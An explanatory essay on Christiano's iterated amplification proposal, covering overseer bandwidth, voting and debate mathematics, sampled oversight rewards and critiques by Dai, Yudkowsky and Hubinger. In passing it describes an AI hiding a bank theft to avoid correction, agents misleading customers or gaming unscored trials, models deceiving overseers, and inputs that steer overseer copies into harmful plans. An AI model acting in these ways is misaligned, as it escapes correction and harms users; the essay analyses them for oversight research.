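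William Saunders, who analysed the proposal at length, called an overseer restricted in this way a low-bandwidth overseer. It may only process inputs from a finite set, and the limit applies to the replies it gets from other copies as well as to the original question. A high-bandwidth overseer can read whatever it likes in the time available, perhaps between fifteen minutes and a day. Saunders worked out roughly what Christiano's two numbers would allow an overseer to see at once:

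| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale pixels with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The first row assumes very predictable prose, in which each word is one of about six likely continuations. An attacker has no reason to write predictably. The overseer might therefore be able to read ten ordinary words at a time but only two or three words of strange text, which most needs careful reading.

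Because the set of inputs is finite, developers could in principle record what the person does with each one and replace the person with the resulting lookup table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do some task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it. The person's common sense helps only to the extent that it shows in replies to tiny fragments. He therefore thinks "AI learns to reason from humans" is the wrong description of the scheme, because people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, in small steps, and the AI would learn from that.

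### What narrow windows cost

Suppose a system has to determine whether a 1,000-word letter contains a threat. An ordinary model can read the letter in one call. If each copy of the model may see only ten words, reading the letter takes 100 calls. Combining the replies in groups of ten takes ten more calls, and combining those ten results takes one more, for a total of 111. With two-word windows and replies combined in pairs, the total would be 999.

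Comparing the number of calls overstates the difference in computation, because each call is small. The 111 calls read a total of about 1,110 words or one-word replies, only slightly more than the length of the letter. But each call needs its own instructions, which may be much longer than ten words, and the system may have to go through the letter again for every new question about it. For example, "Nice shop you have here" is a threat only in some contexts, so a copy that suspects a threat will need to ask about the rest of the letter.

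More calls also mean more random failures. If each call fails one time in a hundred, the chance that at least one of the 111 fails is about 67%. Running each call three times and voting raises the total to 333 calls, not counting any discussion. The repair for attacks therefore increases the need for the repair for random failures, and the increases in calls from the two repairs multiply.

Christiano anticipated the objection that this takes an unreasonable number of calls. He replied that with distillation between rounds, the system doesn't have to divide the text all the way down at once. In the letter example, the developer could first train a model on 100-word passages, using eleven calls for each training answer. With that model's help, a training answer for a whole letter would also take eleven calls, and after another round one call would be enough.

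At that point a single model again reads all 1,000 words. Christiano hopes it will be safe because it has learned from answers that copies worked out in safe pieces, so it shouldn't have picked up the person's weakness for particular phrases or arguments. It may have weaknesses of its own, which he treats as a separate problem. Training it safely also requires what he calls informed oversight, meaning an overseer that understands enough about how the model reached its answer to notice problems with that answer.

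The scheme is useful by Christiano's own standard only if this reply works. In an exchange with Yudkowsky about a different part of the proposal, Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and said he thought even a tenfold one was "almost totally doomed". A product that needed 111 calls for every letter would far exceed that limit if each call used even roughly as much computation as a normal one.

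### Skills that can't be divided

Some human abilities work only on whole inputs. Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the proposal, gave the example of translation. A person who has learned French from thousands of sentences can translate a new one, but they can't explain most of what they know, and they can't use most of that knowledge if they see only two words of the sentence.

Christiano proposed to keep dividing tasks anyway and accept the loss. Translation quality would fall as the pieces got smaller, until the system might know no French and could only advise the user to consult a dictionary. He describes the result as an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion or so most common questions. His concern is whether enough copies of it could still learn to do anything that can be learned, including how to safely use dictionaries, books and human translators. If they could,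 the system could recover the lost skills from outside sources, though it would have to weigh the benefit of each source against the risk of being corrupted by it.

Christiano also thinks less may be lost than one would expect. For translation, he sketched a procedure in which copies list possible meanings of short phrases, combine them, and check how plausible each combination is. For image recognition, he played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. One debater might claim that the image shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and then that two lines meeting at 60 degrees mark the edge of the left ear. The claims get narrower until the judge can settle the dispute by looking at one pixel. Christiano believes the honest player wins easily, and that copies could follow the same chain of claims in reverse, from pixels to cats. Three informal games are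 weak evidence, however, and a translator's sense of tone is harder to put into words than the shape of a cat's ears.

Dai also objected that the translation procedure requires the model to learn linguistics as a step towards learning to translate, although machine learning had produced good translators at a time when it couldn't produce good linguists. If the steps are harder to learn than the task, a developer who trains directly on pairs of sentences will have a good translator sooner. Christiano agreed that iterated amplification in general only works if learning all the subtasks isn't much harder than learning the task itself.

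Dai worried most that helpfulness might be a skill of the same kind. To be helpful, a person relies on a sense of what others mean and want, which they can't fully put into words. An overseer that sees only fragments might read requests too literally without noticing. It could try to learn better judgement from people outside the system, but the same difficulty would arise with them, because large pieces of a problem might corrupt them and small pieces wouldn't bring out what they know.

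Christiano replied that he was asking for less. Suppose a user asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks a bank because it doesn't realise the user would object. He calls this a failure of competence, which he thinks a capable system would easily avoid. Corrigibility would fail if the AI hid the theft to keep the user from correcting it. He hopes for a small core of reasoning that avoids failures of corrigibility from the start and gets better at understanding people as it grows. Dai accepted that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility, but still doubted that such a core could learn enough about people to be useful.

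In a note added later to his original essay on security, Christiano wrote that he still found the basic approach plausible but that "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work." He did not give a reason there. One reason could be that meta-execution loses skills that can't be broken into parts, which he came to think the system would have to recover from outside. Another could be his view that copies can produce a dangerous plan through a series of harmless-looking steps, and limiting what each copy sees does not prevent this.

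### Whether a group inherits its members' good intentions

Yudkowsky made this second problem the centre of his objection. Christiano had told him that, without distillation, the group would consist of people who each live for a single day and pass questions to one another, with nobody aware of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The room as a whole may converse in Chinese although the man doesn't understand a word. Yudkowsky argues that, by the same reasoning, the man can't make the room order the food he likes.

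He thinks that an agent's good intentions can affect only what the agent understands. His example is a group whose members know arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, but who must together invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method of training neural networks. Either some members come to understand the method, which seems impossible in a day, or they carry out steps of a program whose purpose they can't see. If they can't see its purpose, they can't tell whether the knowledge in the program is being used for good or ill, so their decency makes no difference. Narrow windows make this worse, because they are designed to keep every member from seeing the whole.

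Another critic reached a similar conclusion on the grounds that meta-execution appears to be general enough to run any program. An attacker might therefore write an input that leads the copies to carry out a harmful program step by step, without corrupting any of them. Hackers already attack ordinary software in a similar way, by stringing together fragments of a program's own legitimate code. Saunders added that seeing less may also make it harder for the copies to notice such an input, so the group could lose some of the security that each copy gains.

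Christiano agrees that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, and in his printed reply to Yudkowsky he says he isn't claiming that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thinks systems go wrong because of particular optimisation pressures inside them, such as a search for whatever plan scores best on a crude measure of the user's wishes. He plans to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing one, and repeat. He concedes that if the copies did end up running a harmful optimisation, "we're back to square one".

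This answers a claim Christiano never made, that the group must be safe if its members are, but it leaves him with a lot to establish. Somebody has to recognise harmful optimisation while dividing up a task, and he has no precise definition of it. It is also unclear who in a group of low-bandwidth overseers could notice it. The rules for dividing questions would have to exclude it in advance, for subjects that the people who wrote them didn't understand.

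Christiano and Yudkowsky agree, at least in part, on where they differ. Christiano thinks difficult intellectual work can be divided into steps that each make sense to the person doing them, and Yudkowsky doubts this for work as advanced as his example, the invention of Hessian-free optimization. Christiano suggested finding simple, concrete tasks where their intuitions differed and trying them out. He didn't propose trying Yudkowsky's example, since inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

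## What the theory of computing with faulty parts says about the number of calls

Meta-execution needs many more calls than a system that reads its whole input at once, and each call can fail at random. Builders of early computers had a similar problem, because their machines contained thousands of unreliable parts. In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could compute reliably if every part sometimes gave the wrong output, including the parts meant to correct the others. He guessed that it could, since animal brains carry out long chains of computation with unreliable parts. His analysis gives a way to estimate how many copies a vote needs and when no number is enough.

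### When a majority vote helps

Suppose three copies answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which can happen in three ways, each with probability ε²(1 − ε). It is also wrong if all three are, which has probability ε³. Adding these gives the formula used earlier:

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

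For any odd number *k* of copies, the vote fails when more than half are wrong, and the probability of this is the sum of

C(*k*, *i*) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ⁱ

over every *i* from (*k* + 1)/2 to *k*, where C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* copies out of *k*. Three copies bring a 1% error rate down to about 0.03%, five to about 0.001%, and seven to about 0.00003%. Less reliable copies need much larger votes. Brun, Edwards and colleagues (2011), in *Smart Redundancy for Distributed Computation*, calculate that computers which are right 70% of the time need 19 votes to reach 97%, although a server that stops once the result is clear enough needs only 9.4 on average.

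In von Neumann's machine, the part that takes the majority can fail too. Suppose it reports the opposite of the true majority with probability η. The final result is then wrong with probability

η + (1 − 2η)(3ε² − 2ε³)

This is never less than η, so the group can't be more reliable than the part that announces the result. Voting helps only if the new error rate is below ε. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gives a short way to find out when that is possible. The new error rate minus the old one equals

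(1 − 2ε) × [(1 − 2η)ε² − (1 − 2η)ε + η]

If the voters are right more than half the time, the first factor is positive, so voting helps only where the expression in square brackets is negative. That expression is a quadratic in ε, and it can be negative only if (1 − 2η)² > 4η(1 − 2η), which requires η < 1/6.

If the part that counts the votes errs 10% of the time, voting lowers a voters' error rate of 30% to 27% but raises one of 10% to 12%. Repeated voting settles at an error rate of about 15% from either starting point. If the counting part errs 20% of the time, voting raises any error rate below 50%.

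Von Neumann's proof that reliable machines can be built from faulty parts covered only parts that err less than 0.73% of the time. His design alternated layers of computation with layers of voting. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) reports that Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that 1/6 is the exact limit on the error rate for machines made of three-input parts in which each output goes to only one other part. The paper extends the proof to parts with any odd number of inputs. The limit rises to about 23% for five inputs and 27% for seven.

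An ordinary program can count the votes of model copies almost without error. But it can only count answers that match, and answers to open-ended questions rarely do. One copy might answer that falling share prices made households spend less, and another that the loss of wealth reduced consumption. If a further copy has to decide whether these agree, or which answer is best, its mistakes limit the reliability of the whole group. When this judge and each of three voters are wrong 1% of the time, the group uses four calls and is wrong 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than a single call.

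A judge can be more reliable than the voters if it has an easier question, such as whether two short answers mean the same thing. If the judge errs once in 10,000 times, the group's error rate falls to 0.04%. Christiano's approval vote avoids a single judge by having every copy judge every proposal, and a program only has to count the approvals. Mistakes of judgement then affect the votes, and the number of copies the scheme needs depends on how often those mistakes let a bad proposal win.

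### Two rates of improvement

Each further round of three-way voting uses whole groups as the voters, so it triples the number of copies. If the copies always recognise a bad proposal, or if the question has one right answer on which correct copies agree, each round changes an error rate of ε to about 3ε². An error rate of 1% falls to 0.03% after one round and 0.00003% after two, so getting below 0.001% takes two rounds and nine copies.

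The copies may instead be imperfect at recognising bad proposals. If a lone saboteur wins one vote in ten, as in the earlier example, each round multiplies the error rate by about 0.3. Going from 1% to below 0.001% takes six rounds and 729 copies. If each round only halves the error rate, it takes ten rounds and 59,049 copies.

The difference grows as the target becomes stricter. After *r* rounds of squaring, the error rate is about

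(3ε)^(2ʳ) / 3

To reach a target error rate δ, the number of copies has to grow only as log(1/δ) raised to the power 1.58. If each round multiplies the error rate by a constant *c*, the number of copies needed is about

(ε/δ)^(log 3 / log(1/*c*))

For *c* = 0.3, the exponent is 0.91, so each further tenfold reduction in errors multiplies the number of copies by about eight. Reducing a 1% error rate a millionfold would take 27 copies in the fast case and 531,441 in the slow one.

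In the fast case, a single vote among five copies also gets just below 0.001%, with fewer calls than rounds of three. The number of voters in a single large vote only has to grow in proportion to log(1/δ). In the slow case, if the copies make independent mistakes about a proposal, a larger group is less likely to accept a bad one. But if the copies tend to all accept or all reject a given proposal, extra voters mainly make it more likely that one of them is a saboteur.

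Christiano expected the slow case to be typical. If he is right, reliability amplification might be practical for removing a few ordinary failures but not for making an agent a million times as reliable.

### A tree of 1,111 calls

Suppose a question has ten subquestions, each of those has ten more, and each of those has ten more again. The tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 questions. A separate call answers each question, using the answers from the level below, and is wrong 1% of the time. If errors are independent and any error spoils the final answer, the tree without voting gives the right answer about once in 70,000 attempts.

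If several copies answer each question, and the copies working on the next question up all use the winning answer, the results are as follows:

| Votes per question | Total calls | Chance that a given question goes wrong | Chance that the whole tree goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,111 | 1% | 99.999% |
| 3 | 3,333 | 0.03% | 28% |
| 5 | 5,555 | 0.001% | 1.1% |
| 7 | 7,777 | 0.00003% | 0.04% |

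These figures assume that a program counts the votes. If a copy that errs 1% of the time picked each winning answer, the tree would fail about as often as it does without voting. If a developer used 3,333 calls to run three complete trees and voted only once at the end, all three answers would almost certainly be wrong. Later experiments avoid this problem by dividing a task into very small steps and voting on each one.

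The totals in the table assume that the copies share the winning sub-answers. If each copy instead asks its own subquestions, with three copies answering each of them, and so on down the tree, the top level takes 3 calls, the next 90, the one below that 2,700 and the bottom 81,000, or 83,793 in all. The extra calls improve reliability because each copy relies on different sub-answers, so a vote further up can correct a mistake from below. The tree then fails about 0.08% of the time. But seven votes with sharing reduce the failure rate to 0.04% with less than a tenth as many calls.

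Copies can share sub-answers only if they ask the same subquestions. They are likely to do so for a long multiplication, which everyone divides up in much the same way. But if copies are asked whether the crash of 1929 helped to cause the Great Depression, one might look separately at households and banks, another might compare the crash with earlier ones, and a third might work through the events month by month. The answer to "Did banks that lost money on shares lend less?" is of little use to the copy comparing crashes. Open-ended questions therefore push the number of calls towards the second figure.

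The copies could instead vote on how to divide the question and then all work from the winning plan. They could then share work again, but every copy would have to be able to use a plan that another copy wrote, which is the consensus state that Christiano's scheme depends on. In intermediate cases, the copies share only the lower levels of the tree. If they divide only the top question differently, the total is 9,993 calls. If they also differ one level further down, it is 29,793. Questions usually become narrower and more factual towards the bottom of the tree, where most of the calls are, so a real system might share much of its work even when the copies disagree about the overall approach.

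### What happens when something can check the answers

Larger trees need more votes per question, but the number grows slowly. With a million calls in the tree, nine votes per question would give roughly the same failure rate as five votes do with 1,111. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove that this slow growth is unavoidable for some tasks if nothing tells the system whether an answer is right. They consider a chain of *n* steps in which each step depends on the one before. Keeping the chance of failure below δ can take a number of calls on the order of

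*n* log(*n*/δ) / γ²

where γ is the difference between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one. The proof uses a task in which a wrong turn looks exactly like a right one, so later steps never reveal the mistake.

The gap γ can matter more than the length of the chain. If copies choose between two answers and are right 60% of the time, γ is 0.2, and dividing by γ² multiplies the number of calls by 25. For a chain of 1,111 steps and a 1% chance of failure, the lower bound is about 60 calls per step. In the earlier example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, all equally likely, γ is zero, so no number of votes is enough.

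A perfect check on each answer removes the need for voting, because the system can keep trying until an answer passes. If a check takes as much work as a call, the 1,111 steps then take about 2,240 calls and checks, with no chance of failure. If one check can cover several steps with no extra work, the system can reduce the total by checking less often and redoing the whole group of steps if it fails the check. In this example, checking about every ten steps is best and reduces the total to about 1,350. But if checking ten steps takes ten times as much work as checking one, it is best to check every step.

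Zhao and colleagues tested occasional checks with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where the model got about 5% of steps wrong. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains were correct. With a check every four steps, 99 of 100 were correct, and the process used the equivalent of about 25 calls per chain. But the checks came from a program that knew the correct formula for each segment, and nobody has such a program for questions of economic policy.

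Suppose models do the checking, each approving 10% of wrong answers and rejecting 10% of right ones, and the system accepts an answer only if three independent checks all approve it. The 1,111 steps would then take about 6,160 calls and checks and fail 1.5% of the time. Voting five times on each step takes fewer calls and fails less often, because the people or models answering the questions are right more often than the checkers.

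Adding more checks of this kind also becomes steadily less efficient. Each extra check catches some of the remaining wrong answers but also rejects some right ones, which the system then has to produce again. Zhao and colleagues show that the number of calls grows as

*n* (*n*/δ)^α

where α depends on how well the checkers distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is about 0.05 if they make each kind of mistake 10% of the time, 0.42 at 30%, and 1.26 at 40%. The system could avoid this by accepting an answer when most checkers approve it, instead of requiring all of them to.

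These calculations all assume that repeated attempts and checks fail independently. In the experiment with Astra, the model's error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, so a single independent error rate didn't fit the data. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models a similar problem in checking by giving each wrong answer its own probability of passing a check, so a wrong answer that passes one check is more likely to pass the next. Extra votes can't correct errors that all the copies share, so those errors limit how reliable voting can become.

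### Failures that the system can detect

A copy that returns nothing is much easier to handle than one that returns a convincing wrong answer. Suppose every failure in the 1,111-call tree is a timeout or a reply of "I don't know". The system can repeat the failed calls until every question has an answer, which takes about 1,122 calls on average. If it has to make all its calls in advance, three copies per question reduce the tree's failure rate to 0.11%, compared with 28% for undetected errors, because a question now fails only if all three copies do.

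*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) develops a theory of such failures for networks of agents that check one another's work. It represents a task as a set of connected claims, each true or false. Some agents judge single claims, while others test whether a small group of claims is consistent. In this model, an agent may abstain, a test may return no result, and a message between agents may get lost, but any answer that arrives is correct.

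Their example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic slip in step 3. The agents checking steps 1 and 2 approve them, and the agents checking steps 3 and 4 abstain. A test of steps 1 and 4 together passes, which confirms step 4. A test of steps 1, 2 and 3 together fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are known to be sound, the mistake must be in step 3. The network has therefore classified all four steps, even though two agents abstained.

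To predict how well this works in large networks, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik use density evolution, a method from the theory of error-correcting codes that calculates what fraction of the claims will remain unresolved after each round of messages. In a large random network, an agent's neighbours are rarely connected by short routes, so the messages it receives are nearly independent. They can therefore calculate each round's fraction from the previous round's, without simulating the network.

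The classical case uses tests that reveal whether the number of true claims in a group is odd or even. Such a test settles a claim once the network knows all the others in the group. If each claim appears in three tests, each test covers six claims, and a fraction *q* of the claims starts out unresolved, the calculation is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *q* [1 − (1 − *x*ₜ)⁵]²

Here *x*ₜ is the probability that a message from a claim to a test is still blank after *t* rounds. When 40% of claims start unresolved, *x* falls towards zero and the network eventually resolves almost all of them. At 45%, *x* stops falling at about 0.36, and nearly a third of the claims remain unresolved however long the agents continue. The threshold between these two outcomes is close to 43%.

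Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik extend this method to other kinds of tests, including the pass-or-fail kind in the proof example, and to cases where tests and messages can fail. They show that the three kinds of failure can't in general be combined into a single noise level. Depending on the network, a developer may gain more from making tests reliable or from adding agents. Small networks can also get stuck in ways that the average doesn't predict. In the proof example, if the test of steps 1, 2 and 3 and the agent checking step 2 both fail to give a result, further discussion won't locate the mistake. The remedy is to add tests that link the stuck claims to the rest of the network.

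Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik acknowledge that the theory leaves out confident wrong answers and correlated failures. Reliability amplification mainly has to deal with confident wrong answers, since a saboteur will not report that it has failed. The theory may help estimate how many extra calls are needed to handle timeouts and abstentions, but it is little help in estimating how many copies are needed to outvote one that argues for a bad plan.

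### How many human judgements a debate needs

It is often easier to point out a mistake than to avoid making one, and debate, unlike voting, makes use of this. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a human judges who is right. Their theorems are about how many judgements the human has to make, and these judgements are probably the most expensive part of training.

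*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts with a human judge who always gives the same answer to the same question. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the tree of 1,111 calls, the judge would make one judgement instead of 1,111, and would still make only one if the tree grew.

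Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that the judge must read. If a calculation consists of about a million simple logical operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation is in dispute, and three more for that operation's two inputs and claimed output. A calculation with *s* operations needs at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. No method can do much better, because a judge of any question that depends on all *n* bits of its input must read at least log₂ *n* bits. These results assume that the judge makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The 2023 protocol lets an honest debater win with a realistic amount of computation, though *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) notes that the protocol covers a more limited class of problems.

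Human judges can disagree with each other and can answer the same question differently at different times, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also consider a judge who answers each question "yes" with some fixed probability. In their example, a model reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn leaves out a study, claiming that three-quarters of people would find a serious flaw in it. If the other model objects, the system asks a number of people about that study. The first model wins if the share who see a serious flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

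The number of judgements now depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in people's opinions. Suppose that when the probability of a "yes" shifts by at most one percentage point on every question, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* points. The protocol then needs a number of judgements proportional to *K*², however many steps the calculation has. If the calculation has *T* steps, this saves effort only when *K* is well below √*T*. A long calculation that relies on three human judgements is a good candidate for this protocol, since its *K* is at most about 3.

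The theorem is least useful where errors multiply most, as in the tree of 1,111 calls. Because any error there spoils the answer, small changes in all 1,111 judgements can add up, and *K* may be as high as 1,111, whereas √1,111 is only about 33. The constants are also very large. In the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million human judgements even if *K* is 1, although a proof designed to keep this number small could presumably reduce it a great deal. The protocol also guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Raising this to 99% by repeating the debate and taking the majority result would take about 130 debates.

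A judge who gives varying answers is also easier to handle than one who is reliably wrong about certain questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can work with the second kind of judge. A debater could look for the questions the judge gets wrong and steer the argument towards them, which is the kind of failure that security amplification is meant to address.

Debate also reduces the number of human judgements but not the number of model calls. One debater still has to write out every step, and the other has to search those steps for mistakes. Finding a mistake also doesn't produce a correct answer. If each call has a 1% chance of error, an attempt at the 1,111-call tree contains about 11 mistakes on average, so a good critic would reject almost every attempt. The system would still need to vote on the steps, or correct them one by one, to produce an answer that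 a debater could defend.

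## Whether training can absorb the extra calls

Thousands of calls per question would be too many for almost any product, but a developer may need them only during training. Christiano makes this case in an essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI alignment. He aims for "modest additive overhead", meaning overhead that doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem or the capability of the system. He suspects that society could cope if aligned AI were 10% more expensive, or maybe even twice as expensive. He still thinks researchers should aim for zero overhead, because many designs with seemingly minor inefficiencies may turn out to be completely impractical.

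The number of calls needed for training depends on how much work each round can reuse from the one before. With seven votes on each question, the full tree takes 7,777 calls, so running it for each of a million training questions would take 7.8 billion. A finished product that answers a billion questions makes only a billion calls. If the developer instead distils after each level of the tree, a training answer needs only ten subquestions and one call to combine the replies, or 77 calls with seven votes on each. Three rounds of a million questions then take 231 million calls, which adds 23% to the product's billion. Christiano would find that tolerable, but the total depends on each distilled model being as reliable as the vote it learned from.

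### What the overseer has to know

Instead of imitating the overseer, an agent can learn from the overseer's scores. Let A(*a*) be the overseer's score for an action *a*, and V(*a*) the real value of that action to the users. Christiano's condition for a good score is

E[A(*a*) | K] = E[V(*a*) | K]

for every action, where E stands for an expected value and K is whatever the agent knows. An agent that maximises the score then behaves exactly like one that cares about the users' values.

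This condition allows the overseer to be wrong about things the agent couldn't have known either. If a new drug has a side effect that nobody could predict, the overseer will wrongly approve of an agent that recommends it, but a well-meaning agent would have recommended it too. But if the agent knows about the side effect and the overseer doesn't, the agent can get a high score for recommending a harmful drug.

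Christiano thinks the overseer can plausibly know enough because it has much more time than the agent. It might spend several hours on a decision the agent made in a minute, and ask assistants as capable as the agent hundreds of questions. He also says that if developers could build an aligned system with only 10% of the efficiency of an unaligned one, they could use it as the overseer to train an efficient aligned system. He considers a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless in a product, but it might therefore be acceptable in an overseer.

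### Consulting the overseer in one trial in a hundred

An overseer that makes 200 calls would still be expensive if it had to score every action. Christiano suggests combining it with a cheap reward R, such as the amount of money the agent earned. The agent gets R in every trial. In a random fraction ε of trials, the overseer also works out its own score A, and the agent gets an extra reward of (A − R)/ε. The average reward is then

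R + ε × (A − R)/ε = A

so on average the agent gets the same reward as if the overseer had scored every trial. With ε at 1%, the 200-call evaluation costs an average of 2 calls per trial.

Suppose the agent makes money by misleading a customer. The estimated reward for this action is 0.9, but the overseer would give it only 0.1. In 99 trials out of 100, the agent gets 0.9, and in the other it gets 0.9 − 0.8/0.01, or −79.1. The average over the hundred trials is 0.1, the same as the overseer's reward.

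The drawback, as this example also shows, is that the reward becomes very noisy. Its variance for a given action is (A − R)²(1 − ε)/ε, so it grows roughly as 1/ε. The table gives the standard deviation for an easily computed reward that is close to the overseer's score and for one that is further off. It assumes that the agent itself uses one call per trial.

| Share of trials the overseer scores | Average calls per trial | Noise if R is off by 0.1 | Noise if R is off by 0.01 |
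|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 201 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 21 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5% | 2 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 0.05% | 1.1 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The last two rows correspond to Christiano's limits of twice the cost and 10% extra. If R is off by 0.1, staying within 10% extra adds noise of 4.5 to rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent can average out this noise over many trials. To learn one action's average reward to within about 0.01, it needs roughly 9,900 trials when ε is 1% and 99,900 when ε is 0.1%. The overseer scores about 100 of them in either case, so a small ε saves money only if the agent would have run a great many trials anyway.

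Replacing R with a more accurate reward helps more. Christiano proposes training a model to predict the overseer's score A, using its prediction A′ as the reward, and adding a correction of (A − A′)/ε on the fraction ε of trials that the overseer scores. He suggests that ε could be about as large as the predictor's typical error. If that error is 1%, the overseer scores one trial in a hundred and the noise is only about 0.1. He expects the amount of training the predictor needs to depend on how hard it is to learn what people approve of, not on how hard the task is. This is the main reason to hope that the overhead will stay fixed as tasks get harder. Developers could reduce the overhead further by having the overseer score the trials from which the predictor would learn most.

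The method also works only if the agent can't tell which trials the overseer will score. Otherwise, the agent would do best to pursue the proxy reward in all the others. A correct average reward also doesn't prevent harm during training. With ε at 1%, an agent that sometimes deletes customers' files will delete files about 100 times before the overseer scores one of the deletions. The penalty will be large enough to make up for the other 99, but the files will already be lost. Christiano acknowledges that the need to handle adversarial errors, rather than any shortage of information, sets the lower limit on how often the overseer must score trials.

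### Why an overseer's mistakes do less harm in a reward

Training on scores also tolerates an unreliable overseer better than imitation does, since a 1% failure rate shifts an action's average score by at most 0.01. This matters most when failures accumulate across calls. Suppose the group of ten calls that fails 9.6% of the time gives 1 to a destructive action and 0 to a good one whenever it fails. The good action still averages about 0.90 and the destructive one about 0.10, so an agent that has learned these averages never chooses the destructive one. This works as long as the group fails less than half the time, which allows up to 68 calls at a 1% failure rate per call. In effect, training takes a vote over all the times the overseer scored a similar action, without needing extra calls.

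Real agents don't learn perfectly, and sampling makes learning harder. If ε is 1% and the overseer fails in 1% of the trials it scores, a destructive action with a cheap reward of 0 will get a reward of 100 in one trial out of 10,000. Its average reward is still only 0.01, but an agent that learns from a small batch containing that trial could take a large step in the wrong direction.

Scores are also less useful when good and bad actions have similar scores. A 1% failure rate can lower one average by 0.01 and raise another by the same amount, so it can reverse the order of two actions whose true scores differ by less than 0.02. A plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster might have an expected score less than 0.02 below that of a safe plan.

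The averages protect only against random failures. If the overseer always gives a destructive action full marks when shown a particular argument, the average for that action with that argument is 1. An imitator would probably never come across the argument, because the group doesn't use it. An agent that learns from scores may find the argument, because it searches for whatever scores well. Training on scores can therefore replace some reliability amplification, but it makes security amplification more important.

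### What distillation can't restore

Both ways of training introduce new errors, because the model has to do in one call what the group did in dozens and will sometimes fail where the group succeeded. People who discussed the scheme with Christiano report that he sees a big problem with imitation once the amplified system can do things the model is too limited to reproduce.

The compression that saves calls also makes the model harder to supervise. Hubinger notes that a model may become stronger than the systems it learned to imitate if it compresses what they do, and that competitive training requires such compression. The overseer is then no longer guaranteed an advantage over the model.

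In the drug example, another hundred calls may not reveal that the agent knows about the side effect. To find that out, the overseer needs some way to see why the agent made its choice. Christiano's security argument also requires this informed oversight. Hubinger analyses a version in which the amplified system regularly inspects the model for deception and other catastrophic behaviour. He warns that this version may not be competitive in training if the models are never transparent enough to pass inspection, a problem a developer can't solve just by adding calls.

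Distillation can't restore skills that the group lost by dividing up the work, either. If copies that each see two words of a French sentence produce a clumsy translation, the distilled model will learn to produce clumsy translations with less computation. The easily computed reward doesn't help, even if it is a comparison with a good human translation, because the corrections bring its average back to the overseer's score, which leaves out any qualities the overseer can't recognize.

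In Hubinger's terms, this is a failure of performance competitiveness, which cheaper training does not affect. He is fairly optimistic about training because he thinks imitation of human language, with techniques for learning from fewer examples, will probably be competitive for cognitive work such as general decision-making, though not for fine motor control. He also expects the human to drop out of the process fairly quickly, once the model learns to divide up questions itself, which would remove the most expensive part of the overhead.

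Hubinger is less optimistic about a low-bandwidth overseer, which sees only tiny fragments. In an online discussion of how to detect attacks, he wrote that such an overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive, though it would be nice if it worked, and that he would rather handle strange inputs another way, such as by filtering them. He gave no calculation. Another participant recalled that Christiano had been evenly split between the two kinds of overseer when he last discussed them.

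In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky complains that Christiano's answer to one objection tends to make other difficulties worse, and says he can't see a single concrete setup in which every part works at once. The cost argument is open to this complaint, because scores tolerate random failures but encourage a search for attacks, and narrow windows make attacks harder but sacrifice skills.

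### The experiments of 2018

In the first training experiments, the extra calls only doubled the computation per question. Christiano and colleagues needed between 3 and 10 calls to the main model, and as many to the model that imitated the human, to produce one training answer. But they used each answer about ten times before discarding it, so producing the answers took roughly as long as learning from them. A second machine could produce the answers at the same time, and training then took no longer by the clock.

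Redundancy would have raised this ratio. If ordinary training takes 1 unit of compute and producing the answers takes another, three-way voting on every call would raise the compute for answers to 3 units and the total to 4. That is well above the limit of twice the compute of ordinary training, though the increase would apply only during training.

The program that played the human's part answered relatively few queries in each task:

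| Task | Queries to the program |
|---|---|
| Evaluating a variable in a list of assignments | 6,000 |
| Applying a permutation repeatedly | 7,000 |
| Adding up values that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Finding the label of a connected group of points | 20,000 |
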